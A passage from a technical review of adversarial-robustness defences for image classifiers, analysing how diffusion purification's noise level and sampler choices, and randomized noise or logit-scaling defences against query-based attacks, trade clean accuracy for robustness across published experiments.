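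At $t^* = 30$ the noise is less than twice the size of the perturbation, so the diffusion model may keep much of the perturbation as part of the picture. At high $t^*$ the noise also hides the image's content. Suppose an image is a single number, either −1 or 1, and the backward process returns each noisy value to the nearer of the two. Starting from 1, it returns −1 in 0.2% of cases at $t^* = 100$, 8% at 200 and 21% at 300. A real image can tolerate more noise because many values carry its content together, but with enough noise the model will also reconstruct a convincing picture of the wrong thing.

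The attacker coordinates thousands of small changes, so the perturbation is larger relative to the noise than the last column of the table suggests. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 channel values. If the attacker changes them all by the full amount, the perturbation at $t^* = 100$ has an L2 norm of about 3.3, which is ten times the noise's standard deviation of 0.32 along the perturbation's direction. It would take about 500 steps to reduce the perturbation to one standard deviation, and by then the noise would be 3.5 times as strong as the faded image. Noise alone therefore doesn't erase the perturbation at the usual settings, and the defence also depends on how the diffusion model responds to what remains.

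Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and adversarial images become more alike as $t^*$ rises, but not that they are close at any practical setting. They also prove an upper bound on the distance between the clean image and the purified one. This bound grows with $t^*$ and is very loose. For a CIFAR-10 image at $t^* = 0.1$, one of its terms is about 27, compared with 3.5 for the largest perturbation.

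### Sweeps of the noise level

Nie and colleagues varied $t^*$ on CIFAR-10 against three attacks: AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 per channel value, AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5, and StAdv, which bends the image slightly. As $t^*$ rose, clean accuracy fell steadily, while accuracy under each attack rose and then fell. They report best values of 0.075 for the 8/255 budget, 0.1 for the L2 budget and 0.15 for StAdv. The first two values are probably swapped, because the main results use 0.1 for the 8/255 budget and 0.075 for the L2 budget, and they explain the order of the best values by saying that the L2 attack disturbs images least.

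The best value also depends on the images. Nie and colleagues used 0.15 on ImageNet, and 0.4 and 0.5 on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. At 0.5, where the schedule above gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.96, a classifier still correctly classified 93.8% of images by whether the person was wearing glasses. A value tuned on CIFAR-10 would be far too low for this task.

These sweeps relied on weak attacks. Computing an exact gradient through a hundred denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients directly through a surrogate, a version of the denoising process with fewer steps. On CIFAR-10 at $t^* = 0.1$, DiffPure's accuracy under PGD with EOT was 74.4% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.8% when it used a 20-step surrogate.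 Shorter surrogates weakened the attack, with accuracy at 50.1% for ten steps and 62.9% for four.

Lee and Kim also measured 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, but they ran it for only 100 steps, compared with 200 for PGD. The gap in accuracy between the two attacks widened as $t^*$ rose, so a sweep of $t^*$ that used AutoAttack would overstate the benefit of more noise.

Lee and Kim's own sweep of $t^*$ used 200 steps of PGD, 20 draws per step, 512 CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255. As $t^*$ rose from 30 to 300, clean accuracy fell throughout, while adversarial accuracy peaked at $t^* = 200$, twice the value that Nie and colleagues used. Lee and Kim also cut the defence to five denoising steps, so the stronger attack may not be the only reason the peak moved. They report a similar pattern on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and only 20 attack steps.

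Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, looked more closely at part of this range. They used the DDIM sampler with five denoising steps and the same budget on CIFAR-10:

| $t^*$ | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| Adversarial accuracy (%) | 42.2 | 43.8 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 49.0 |

Over this range, increasing $t^*$ by 50% raises accuracy under attack by about seven points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4.5. An error of ten or twenty steps matters little. On ImageNet, the figures from Pei and colleagues described earlier show a much worse trade-off at higher settings, where clean accuracy falls by 12 points and accuracy under attack rises by only one.

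For some classifiers the best $t^*$ may be zero. Lee and Kim put the same kind of purification in front of two adversarially trained networks. Adversarial accuracy fell from 69.0% without purification to 58.2% at $t^* = 100$ and 53.0% at $t^* = 200$ for one network, and from 55.3% to 54.0% and 51.5% for the other. Nie and colleagues had found that purification improved an adversarially trained network, but they had used the weaker attack.

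### Samplers and denoising steps

The choice of sampler also seemed to matter more under weak attacks. In the original tests, replacing DiffPure's random backward process with a deterministic one reduced adversarial accuracy from 70.6% to 39.9%, a gap of 31 points. Under Lee and Kim's stronger attack, accuracy was 46.8% with the random process and 36.0% with the deterministic one, a gap of 11 points.

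Li and colleagues had enough computing power to use exact gradients, with 200 steps of PGD and 20 draws per step. They compared DDPM and DDIM, the random and deterministic samplers, at $t^* = 100$:

| Denoising steps | DDPM, clean | DDPM, attacked | DDIM, clean | DDIM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 45.8% | 93.5% | 41.2% |
| 10 | 84.8% | 41.0% | 92.2% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 31.3% | 92.4% | 42.2% |
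| 1 | 17.6% | not tested | 91.8% | 41.4% |

DDIM has almost the same accuracy under attack with one step as with a hundred. DDPM is about five points more accurate under attack at 100 steps, but its accuracy drops sharply when the number of steps is cut to save time. DDIM is therefore the better choice when there isn't time for many steps.

The number of steps at which DDPM fails depends on the implementation. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), DDPM with five steps gave only 49.5% clean accuracy and 21.8% accuracy under attack. With 20 steps it gave 81.5% and 45.2%, close to the results with 100 steps.

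The effect of the sampler also depends on $t^*$. In Lee and Kim's tests at $t^* = 100$, accuracy under attack was 44.8% with DDPM and 37.2% with DDIM. At $t^* = 200$, DDIM was slightly ahead, with 51.3% to DDPM's 50.4%, but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs. An operator who chooses a sampler at $t^* = 100$ and then raises $t^*$ could end up with the one that is less accurate under attack.

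### Guidance and repeated runs

Guidance helps the defence preserve the image's content, but it can also preserve the adversarial perturbation. Lee and Kim tested a guided defence called GDMP on CIFAR-10, using two measures of how much the image differs from the input. MSE is the average squared difference between the pixels, and SSIM compares local structure.

| Guidance | Clean | Attacked with BPDA | Attacked with PGD and EOT |
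|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| MSE | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Guidance seems to raise clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness under BPDA, but it removes much or nearly all of the protection under the stronger attack. Liu and colleagues found a far smaller effect, with adversarial accuracy of 40.8% without guidance, 41.0% with MSE guidance and 38.2% with SSIM guidance. Their attack used 20 steps and 10 draws per step, while Lee and Kim's used 200 steps and 20 draws, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) says that guided methods also lack basic advice on evaluation and settings.

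Purifying an image several times in a row has much the same effect as raising $t^*$. On ImageNet, a second purification raised adversarial accuracy from 19.8% to 25.0%, measured under the stronger of two attacks in each case, and lowered clean accuracy from 64.8% to 59.1%. Averaging separate runs instead recovers some of the clean accuracy lost to a high $t^*$. At $t^* = 200$ on CIFAR-10, averaging 40 runs raised clean accuracy by about eight points and left adversarial accuracy roughly unchanged, but each prediction takes 40 times the computation.

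Lee and Kim used these results to design a defence with eight purifications in a row: four with 30 forward steps, two with 50 and two with 125. It also averages ten runs. On CIFAR-10 it kept 55.8% accuracy under attack, nine percentage points more than DiffPure. But they needed a different schedule for each dataset, ending with 200 steps on ImageNet and 80 on SVHN. The attack had to approximate the eight purifications with at most four. They tried six approximations and reported the most damaging, but an exact attack might reduce accuracy further.

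### When the attacker knows the random draws

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) cites two estimates of how well diffusion purification works on CIFAR-10: 45.83% from Li and colleagues and 16.8% from Liu and colleagues. The estimates differ mainly because of differences in what the attacker knows.

The first figure is the 100-step DDPM result in the sampler table above. It comes from an ordinary white-box attack, so the attacker doesn't know the random draws. Giving the attack more steps or more draws per step didn't make it noticeably stronger. Li and colleagues compare their result with 51.13%, which Lee and Kim obtained with a larger classifier than they used for their 46.8% result.

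For the second figure, the attacker also knows the exact noise that the defence will use on this input in both the forward and reverse processes. Liu and colleagues call this the deterministic white-box setting and note that it could arise if the attacker learned the seed of the random number generator. An operator who fixed the seed to make results reproducible might create this weakness.

Liu and Wei tested how an attacker's knowledge of the random draws affects accuracy. PGD left 71.9% accuracy when the draws were unknown and 23.7% when the attacker knew them. Using EOT against unknown draws left 59.3%. All three tests used the DDPM sampler and $t^* = 100$, so none of these differences is an effect of the defence's parameters.

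Liu and Wei conclude that most of the robustness in earlier reports was gradient masking, meaning that the randomness merely kept attackers from finding good perturbations. That goes too far for a system whose draws really are secret. Let $a(\delta,\theta)$ be 1 if the defence classifies the image correctly with perturbation $\delta$ and draws $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\min_{\delta} a(\delta,\theta)\Big] \;\le\; \min_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[a(\delta,\theta)\big].$$

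On the left, the attacker sees the draws and picks a different perturbation for each set of them. On the right, one perturbation has to work against every set. This is harder even for a perfect attacker, so part of the gap may be real protection.

The true accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know the draws should therefore lie between the two measurements, 23.7% and 59.3%, if PGD came close to the best possible attack when it knew the draws. The upper figure is probably too high, because Liu and colleagues got 41.0% for a similar defence with 200 steps and 20 draws per step.

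Measurements by Liu and Wei also suggest how much a better attack could gain. They compared perturbations made for the same image under two different sets of draws and found an average correlation of 0.08. If every pair of such perturbations had that correlation, the best single compromise between them would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.08} \approx 0.28$ with each. The EOT perturbations reached 0.17, so an attacker could do better than EOT did, but no single perturbation could come close to matching every set of draws. This estimate assumes that each set of draws has one main direction of weakness, which roughly fits their finding that a network's output changes abruptly as a perturbation turns towards the most damaging direction.

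### Why more noise helps even without secrecy

Liu and Wei found that purification usually moves an adversarial image further from the clean image, whereas Nie and colleagues suggested that it recovers the clean image. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance to the clean image rose from 1.08 to 3.64 after purification with DDPM. Most of that movement comes from the defence's random draws.

With the random draws fixed, however, purification brings nearby images closer together. Liu and Wei purified a set of slightly altered copies of an image using the same draws, and the copies' average distance from their centre fell from 1.00 to 0.24. A small change to the input therefore produces a much smaller change in what the classifier receives, which makes it harder for an attacker to push the image across a decision boundary. The compression is weaker for changes that turn one realistic image into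 another, because the diffusion model removes changes that make an image unrealistic.

Raising $t^*$ increases the compression. Liu and Wei measured adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at five noise levels, against an attacker who knew the random draws and had a perturbation budget of 8/255. The reverse-only version runs the reverse process without first adding forward noise.

| $t^*$ | DDPM | Reverse-only | DDIM |
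|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 8.6% | 18.5% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 23.7% | 34.9% | 10.9% |
| 150 | 35.3% | 43.0% | 15.6% |

This is the clearest evidence that $t^*$ affects robustness itself, since no hidden randomness could have weakened the attack. Values of $t^*$ below 50 give very little protection by this measure. Accuracy was still rising at 150, so the sweep doesn't show which value is best. DDIM's stability across step counts looks less impressive here, because its protection depends more on secret random draws than DDPM's does. The reverse-only version did better than DDPM at every level, which suggests that the backward process provides much of the protection that doesn't depend on secrecy.

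### Do newer designs make the choice easier?

A new design could make $t^*$ easier to choose by widening the range of values that work. It could also raise the best score by adding parameters that also need tuning.

Li and colleagues retrain the diffusion model to turn noisy adversarial images into clean ones. On CIFAR-10, this raised adversarial accuracy by an average of 4.4 points over DiffPure at similar clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues also train the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations. Under their 200-step attack, this raised DiffPure's accuracy from 48.9% to 55.8%. Accuracy also improved when the attacker knew the random draws, so the gain doesn't come only from hiding them from the attacker.

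The training by Liu and colleagues makes adversarial accuracy slightly less sensitive to the number of denoising steps. Cutting DDPM from 100 steps to ten lowered adversarial accuracy by 10.6 points with an ordinary model and by 8.4 points with the retrained one. The training requires three new parameters that control the strength of the perturbations, but an operator who downloads the finished model doesn't have to choose them, so they are less of a burden than the parameters of the running defence.

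The frequency-domain method of Pei and colleagues (2025) modifies the backward process of the running defence. It keeps coarse, low-frequency information from the input, where adversarial perturbations do less damage, and lets the diffusion model rebuild the fine detail. This should allow more noise for the same loss of content, but it adds three parameters that Pei and colleagues tuned only partly together. Like guidance, the method also returns part of the attacked image to the output. GDMP's results under BPDA show that this can look harmless until an attacker uses gradients from the whole process, so a convincing test of the three parameters would need such gradients at each setting.

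*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) targets the limit on noise more directly. It adds much more noise than DiffPure, then repeatedly corrects the image so that it ends up in a ring around the input. The outer edge keeps the content from drifting too far, and the inner edge keeps the result from coming so close to the input that the perturbation survives. The defence also adds extra noise during denoising. If the correction works as intended, a wide range of noise levels should give good clean accuracy. But the operator must set the ring's size, the correction schedule and the amount of extra noise as well as the initial noise level.

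Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% adversarial accuracy on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, which they call a record, 2.07 points above the previous best. They measured it with AutoAttack, which overstated DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 17 points compared with PGD and EOT. Nie and colleagues had already reported 44.39% under AutoAttack with one of their classifiers, though they used adjoint gradients, so whether 44.23% is a record depends on which earlier tests one accepts.

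NADD is easier to test because it runs faster. It takes 29 denoising steps and about one second per ImageNet image, compared with 620 steps and 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's eight-purification defence. With so few steps, an attacker can compute exact gradients through the whole process. Li and colleagues' attack on DiffPure needed 400,000 runs of the diffusion network for a single image, so a careful sweep of several of DiffPure's parameters would take a very large amount of computation.

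Nguyen and colleagues say that their defence doesn't rely on gradient obfuscation, yet they conjecture that more noise helps by deceiving white-box attacks. Repeating the sweep over noise levels with an attacker who knows the random draws would show how much of the gain depends on keeping them secret. Running the sweep with and without the ring correction, and reporting clean accuracy each time, would show whether the correction widens the range of usable noise levels or mainly raises the score at one well-tuned setting.

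## Random noise against query-based attacks

A query-based attacker works only from the network's outputs, so random noise can hinder the attack by making the outputs for two similar images hard to compare. The noise is typically 0.01 or 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale, much less than is used for certificates, so the defence can often use an ordinary network without retraining it.

### How an attacker compares scores

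Most attacks in this section are score-based, meaning the attacker receives a score for every class and not only the winning label. The attacker tracks the margin $f(x)$, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The network misclassifies the image once the margin is negative.

At each step the attacker picks a random direction $u$, moves the image a small distance $\mu$ along it, and compares $f(x+\mu u)$ with $f(x)$. A random-search attack keeps the change if the margin fell and discards it otherwise. One example is the Square attack, which changes square blocks of pixels. A gradient-estimation attack such as NES (natural evolution strategies) instead averages many estimates of the form

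$$\frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u.$$

Both methods depend on small differences. If a step lowers the margin from 2.00 to 1.98 and noise shifts each measurement by about 0.05, the attacker can easily mistake the fall for a rise.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied a defence that adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\nu$ to every query. The defence runs the network only once per query, because averaging over several draws would help the attacker. They also tested it with a network fine-tuned on noisy images, which can tolerate a higher $\nu$.

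### The linear case

Suppose the margin is a linear function of the image with gradient $g$, and $u$ is a standard Gaussian vector. With independent noise $v_1$ and $v_2$ on the two queries, the attacker measures

$$f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-f(x+\nu v_2)=\mu\, g\cdot u+\nu\, g\cdot(v_1-v_2).$$

The first term is the signal, with variance $\mu^2\|g\|^2$. The second is the noise, with variance $2\nu^2\|g\|^2$, because both queries contribute. The ratio of signal variance to noise variance is therefore

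$$\frac{\mu^2}{2\nu^2}.$$

The steepness of the network cancels out. If the attacker queries each of the two points $k$ times and averages the answers, the noise variance falls by a factor of $k$ and the ratio becomes $k\mu^2/2\nu^2$. The share of comparisons that point the wrong way is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\nu}{\mu\sqrt{k}}\right).$$

If the attacker uses steps of 0.01 and the operator doubles $\nu$ from 0.01 to 0.02, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and wrong comparisons rise from 30% to 39%. Querying each point four times brings the share of wrong comparisons back to 30%, so a random-search attack that took 1,000 queries would take 4,000.

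The attacker can also restore the ratio without extra queries by doubling $\mu$, as long as the network stays roughly linear over the longer step. Increasing $\mu$ tenfold raises the ratio as much as repeating each query a hundred times.

Even with $\mu$ fixed, a gradient-estimation attack does better to use extra queries on new directions than on repeating comparisons, because new directions average out the noise and also add information about the gradient. On an image with many pixels, the noise multiplies the number of comparisons needed for an equally good estimate by about $1+2\nu^2/\mu^2$. If the attacker makes each comparison $k$ times, the total number of queries is proportional to $k+2\nu^2/\mu^2$, which is lowest at $k=1$.

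### Comparison with the published theorem

The main theorem of Qin and colleagues covers gradient-estimation attacks on any network whose scores change at a limited rate. Their bound on the number of queries grows with $(\nu/\mu+\sqrt{2}/2)^2$. Dividing by its value at zero noise gives $(1+\sqrt{2}\,\nu/\mu)^2$, which can be set beside the linear case:

| $\nu/\mu$ | Signal ÷ noise | Wrong comparisons | Extra cost, linear case | Extra cost, theorem |
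|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 1.5× | 2.9× |
| 1 | 0.5 | 30% | 3× | 5.8× |
| 2 | 0.125 | 39% | 9× | 15× |
| 4 | 0.031 | 44% | 33× | 44× |
| 20 | 0.001 | 49% | 801× | 858× |

The two agree closely when the noise is much larger than the attacker's step, and in both cases doubling $\nu$ then requires about four times as many queries. But the theorem gives only an upper bound. An attacker needs at most about that many queries, and a cleverer one might need fewer. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) make this objection in *Dashed Line Defense*, saying that a defence needs a lower bound, and they also consider the theory's smoothness assumptions too restrictive. The linear case gives exact values, but real networks are only approximately linear over short distances.

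A second theorem covers attackers who average repeated queries. Its bound keeps a term proportional to $\nu^4/\mu^2$ even as the number of repeats grows without limit, and Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has only a limited effect on their defence. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the leftover term comes from the method of proof. With enough repeats, the attacker learns the exact scores of a fixed function, the average of the network over the noise, which is no steeper than the original network. Applying the first theorem to this function with $\nu=0$ gives a bound that doesn't depend on the noise. Noise could still help if the averaged network is harder to fool, but it would no longer hide differences between scores.

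### What the noise costs in clean accuracy

In the linear case, noise moves the margin by about $\nu\|g\|$. An image with a much larger margin keeps its label, but the noise hides the small differences that the attacker needs, so a little noise can slow an attack without changing many predictions. The rate of label flips can rise quickly with the noise level, though. If an image's margin is three times the standard deviation of the noise in its score, the noise flips the label 0.13% of the time. Doubling the noise level raises this to 6.7%.

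Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, tested two noise levels on four networks as a rival to their own defence. Each attack had 10,000 queries and a budget of 0.05 per channel value:

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy lost, $\nu=0.01$ | Clean accuracy lost, $\nu=0.02$ | Square success, $\nu=0.01$ | Square success, $\nu=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.8 points | 3.4 points | 90% | 79% |
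| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 69% | 55% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 1.1 points | 4.0 points | 82% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.9 points | 2.1 points | 86% | 75% |

Doubling the noise multiplied the loss of clean accuracy by between 2.3 and 4.6. On VGG-16, clean accuracy fell by a further 0.4 points, while the attack's success fell by 14 points. On WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy fell by a further 2.9 points and the attack's success by less than six. A noise level that suits one network can therefore be a poor choice for another trained on the same images.

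More noise didn't help against every attack. Bandit, a gradient-estimation attack that reuses information from earlier steps, succeeded more often on all four networks when $\nu$ doubled. On ResNet-18, for example, its success rate rose from 47% to 55%. This may be because heavier noise causes more chance misclassifications, which count as successes if the attack stops at the first misclassification.

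### The noise sweeps

Qin and colleagues tested gradient-estimation attacks with noise sizes $\nu$ of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 and attacker step sizes $\mu$ from 0.0001 to 0.05. Attacks generally failed more often as $\nu/\mu$ rose, as the theory predicts. However, with $\nu$ and $\mu$ both at 0.01, the NES attack succeeded almost every time on a CIFAR-10 network. Small noise therefore seems to protect mainly against attackers who use even smaller steps.

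The attacker can't increase the step size $\mu$ indefinitely. On ImageNet, raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the success rate of NES from 94.9% to 77.2%, because the longer steps gave less accurate gradient estimates. An operator who knew the largest useful step could set the noise scale $\nu$ well above it, but that much noise might reduce clean accuracy too much.

For their main comparison, Qin and colleagues tuned both the step and the number of repeats for each attack. They used $\nu=0.02$ with an ordinary network and 0.05 with a fine-tuned or adversarially trained one, because those networks keep more accuracy under noise. They describe the choice as a balance between clean accuracy and protection but set no numerical target for either. These are their results for two of the attacks:

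| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, NES success | CIFAR-10, Square success | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, NES success | ImageNet, Square success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 74.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 95.0% | 88.4% | 73.0% | 75.5% | 89.9% |
| Fine-tuning and noise of 0.05 | 92.4% | 48.4% | 62.2% | 71.2% | 57.9% | 85.4% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 19.3% | 50.1% | 61.6% | 27.6% | 84.1% |
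| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 87.4% | 15.8% | 27.0% | 58.2% | 13.6% | 61.4% |

In the linear case, raising $\nu$ from 0.02 to 0.05 should make the attacker use about six times as many queries for the same accuracy. On ImageNet, the same change lowered the Square attack's success rate by only 4.5 points. That attack normally needs fewer than 100 queries on this network, so even a sixfold increase would stay well within the limit of 10,000.

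Some of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from fine-tuning the network on noise. Without any noise on the queries, fine-tuning reduced the success rate of NES to 59.3%, although the Square attack still succeeded 93.9% of the time. The comparison between 0.02 and 0.05 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the noise level.

### Noise on internal features

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to the outputs of layers inside the network. If $h$ denotes those outputs, the ratio of signal to noise in the linear case becomes

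$$\frac{\mu^2\,\|\nabla_x f\|^2}{2\nu^2\,\|\nabla_h f\|^2}.$$

Noise of a given size hides more of the attacker's steps when the margin is steep with respect to the chosen layer, but it can also flip more labels. The useful layers are those where the noise hides the steps on most images while flipping few labels. The paper's theorem on wrong comparisons has the same arctangent form as the formula above, but uses $\mu$ and $\nu$ for variances.

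They chose the noise level by the accuracy it cost. On ImageNet they allowed clean accuracy to fall by about 1% or 2%, and on CIFAR-10 by about 2% or 4%, then compared input and feature noise at the same allowance. This gives two kinds of noise with different units a common scale. These are the ImageNet accuracies after 10,000 queries of the Square attack:

| Network | Input noise, 1% loss | Input noise, 2% loss | Feature noise, 1% loss | Feature noise, 2% loss |
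|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.5% | 39.8% | 36.0% | 41.5% |
| VGG19 | 6.9% | 17.8% | 21.6% | 22.2% |
| DeiT | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 69.0% |
| ViT | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.2% | 62.9% |

Doubling the allowance changed accuracy under attack by less than six points on three of the four networks for either type of noise, and it did not improve accuracy on DeiT. The noise level mattered more against NES, where the larger allowance raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 23.9% to 41.5% with input noise and from 16.8% to 40.6% with feature noise.

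Feature noise has its largest advantage at the 1% allowance on VGG19, but the two defences are not closely matched there, since feature noise lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points and input noise by 1.0. On CIFAR-10, the two versions of VGG19 had almost identical clean accuracy (94.9%), and accuracy under the Square attack was 58.4% with feature noise and 27.1% with input noise. Feature noise therefore does have an advantage on VGG19 against this attack, but the advantage is much smaller or absent on the other networks.

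Accuracy under attack also depends on which layer receives the noise. On CIFAR-10, with the noise level fixed, accuracy against the Square attack with 1,000 queries ranged from 50.6% to 63.0% across four layers of VGG19, and from 48.3% to 77.3% across four layers of ViT. Accuracy was highest at the earliest of the four layers on ViT and at the third on VGG19.

Feature noise also needs tuning for each network. Dashtbani and colleagues searched for good noise levels and settled on standard deviations of 0.35 for VGG-16, 0.7 for WideResNet-28-10, 2.5 for ResNet-18 and 3.0 for ResNet-50. An allowed loss of accuracy is easier to carry over to a new network than a noise level, but the operator still has to search for the matching noise level.

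### When repeated queries help the attacker

Nguyen and colleagues also attacked VGG19 on CIFAR-10 with averaging. Each row below uses 10,000 queries in total and a defence with about 94.9% clean accuracy. The percentages are accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Noise | No repeats | Ten repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Input | 27.1% | 3.2% |
| Square | Feature | 58.4% | 23.1% |
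| SignHunter | Input | 21.8% | 7.6% |
| SignHunter | Feature | 42.4% | 17.0% |
| NES | Input | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| NES | Feature | 77.9% | 86.0% |

Averaging repeated queries made both search attacks much stronger and NES weaker, which is consistent with the linear case. A search attack uses one comparison to decide whether to keep a change, and a wrong decision affects the image until a later step undoes it. NES already averages over directions, so repeating queries mostly reduces the number of directions it can sample.

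The results of Qin and colleagues with $\nu=0.02$ fit the same pattern. Ten repeats raised the success of the Square attack within 10,000 queries from 69.9% to 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.7% to 82.9% on ImageNet. Their NES attack used steps of only 0.001, so the formula gives almost the same value without repeats (801) as with ten (810). Its success rate changed from 51.6% to 55.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.8% to 21.9% on ImageNet.

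Tests at different noise levels should therefore adapt search attacks by averaging over repeated queries, and gradient-estimation attacks by using longer steps. If NES is tested with more repeats but the same step, a noise level could appear to resist adaptive attacks only because the attack was adapted in the wrong way.

### Random scaling of the scores

Random Logit Scaling leaves the input unchanged and multiplies all the raw output scores (logits) by one random positive number $m$, drawn anew for each query from a uniform distribution between $a$ and $b$. The order of the classes stays the same, so clean accuracy doesn't change at any setting, but the confidence scores become less reliable. On ResNet-18, the expected calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence differs from actual accuracy, rose from 0.027 without a defence to 0.040 with a range of 0.5 to 10 and 0.045 with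 a range of 0.5 to 1,000. Input noise of 0.02 also gave 0.045.

Dashtbani and colleagues swept the range on ResNet-18, using the Square attack and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Raising the upper end from 10 to 1,000 lowered the attack's success rate from 69.3% to 53.0%. Keeping the upper end at 10 and reducing the lower end from 0.5 to 0.1 lowered it to 57.9%. The widest ranges did best, so the sweep doesn't locate an optimum. In a separate test on 1,000 images, the ranges 0.5–10 and 0.5–1,000 gave 59.9% and 43.1%, about 10 points lower than in the sweep. Sampling error would rarely account for more than three or four points of that gap, so small differences between their experiments mean little.

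Wide ranges probably work by hiding the scores almost completely. When the multiplier is drawn from between 0.5 and 1,000, about 99% of draws exceed 10. Multiplying the logits by such a large number pushes the top class's probability very close to 1, so the attacker receives little more than a label.

They tested averaging with the Square attack on ResNet-18, using 2,000 images for up to 10 repeats and 1,000 images for more. Up to 10 repeats, the attack had at most 1,000 steps. These are the success rates:

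| Defence | 1 repeat | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 100 | 36.0% | 42.8% | 44.9% | 63.9% | 72.9% | 71.9% |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 70.1% | 73.2% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 83.7% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 91.4% | 84.9% |
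| Feature noise, 2.5 | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 86.6% | 83.9% |

The paper summarises the attack with ten queries per point as almost 80% successful against input noise and 70% against feature noise, although the actual figures for input noise are 82.7% and, when the noise is doubled, 74.2%. Doubling the input noise made no difference to the attack's success with one query per point. It lowered success by 8.5 percentage points with ten queries and by only two with 25. Success against input noise fell as the number of queries per point increased further, probably because a fixed query limit left the attack with fewer steps.

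The scaling range that appears best also depends on the number of repeats. With ten repeats, the widest range is 13 points better for the operator than the narrowest. With 25 it is 13 points worse, and with 100 the two are about equal. Anyone who stopped testing at ten repeats would have recommended the widest range with some confidence.

Dashtbani and colleagues were testing their own method against its rivals. They did tune the feature noise for each network, and they report some results where input noise did better. The choice of adaptive attack is a bigger concern, because averaging isn't the obvious way to attack a common multiplier. They assume that the attacker receives the scaled logits, and in that case $m$ cancels from a ratio such as

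$$\frac{m z_1-m z_2}{m z_1-m z_3}=\frac{z_1-z_2}{z_1-z_3}.$$

If the three highest logits are 6, 4 and 1, this ratio is 0.4 whatever the value of $m$, and it reaches zero when the top two classes tie. An attacker could minimise it with one query per point and no randomness. The same calculation works on the logarithms of probabilities, unless rounding has turned the small probabilities into zero. The averaging results therefore probably overstate the protection at every range, and a sweep under this attack might show that the range affects protection only through rounding.

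Scaling also does nothing against attackers who use only the label. Input noise can help against these attackers because it sometimes changes the label near a decision boundary. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, input noise raised ResNet-50's accuracy under SignFlip, a label-only attack, from 20.5% to 85.5%.

### Defences that mislead without randomness

Fu and colleagues object that noise on the input affects the scores unpredictably and can change the predicted label. Noise of 0.01 caused the networks to misclassify between 1.4% and 2.6% of the ImageNet images they had first classified correctly, and noise of 0.02 between 2.5% and 4.3%. The researchers ran four versions of the Square attack with 2,500 queries each. Against the most damaging version in each case, doubling the noise raised accuracy from 46.4% to 53.1% on WideResNet-50, from 49.8% to 53.8% on RegNet-Y, and from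 71.3% to 73.0% on MaxViT-T. None of the four versions averages repeated queries, so these figures are probably too favourable to input noise.

Their own Dashed Line Defense changes the margin after the network has run, without changing the predicted label. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$. Within each interval, the reported margin follows a rising line and a falling line in alternate narrow bands, so a lower reported margin may mean either progress or a setback for the attacker. With $\tau=6$, the defence's worst results on the same three networks were 60.9%, 66.3% and 81.4%.

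The standard version is deterministic, so repeated queries reveal nothing new. Fu and colleagues also describe a random version that picks the rising line with probability $p$, and they say that it is easier to bypass. The formulas show how averaging would do this. The rising line has slope $1-h$ and the falling one slope $-h$, where $h$ is another parameter, so the average answer has slope

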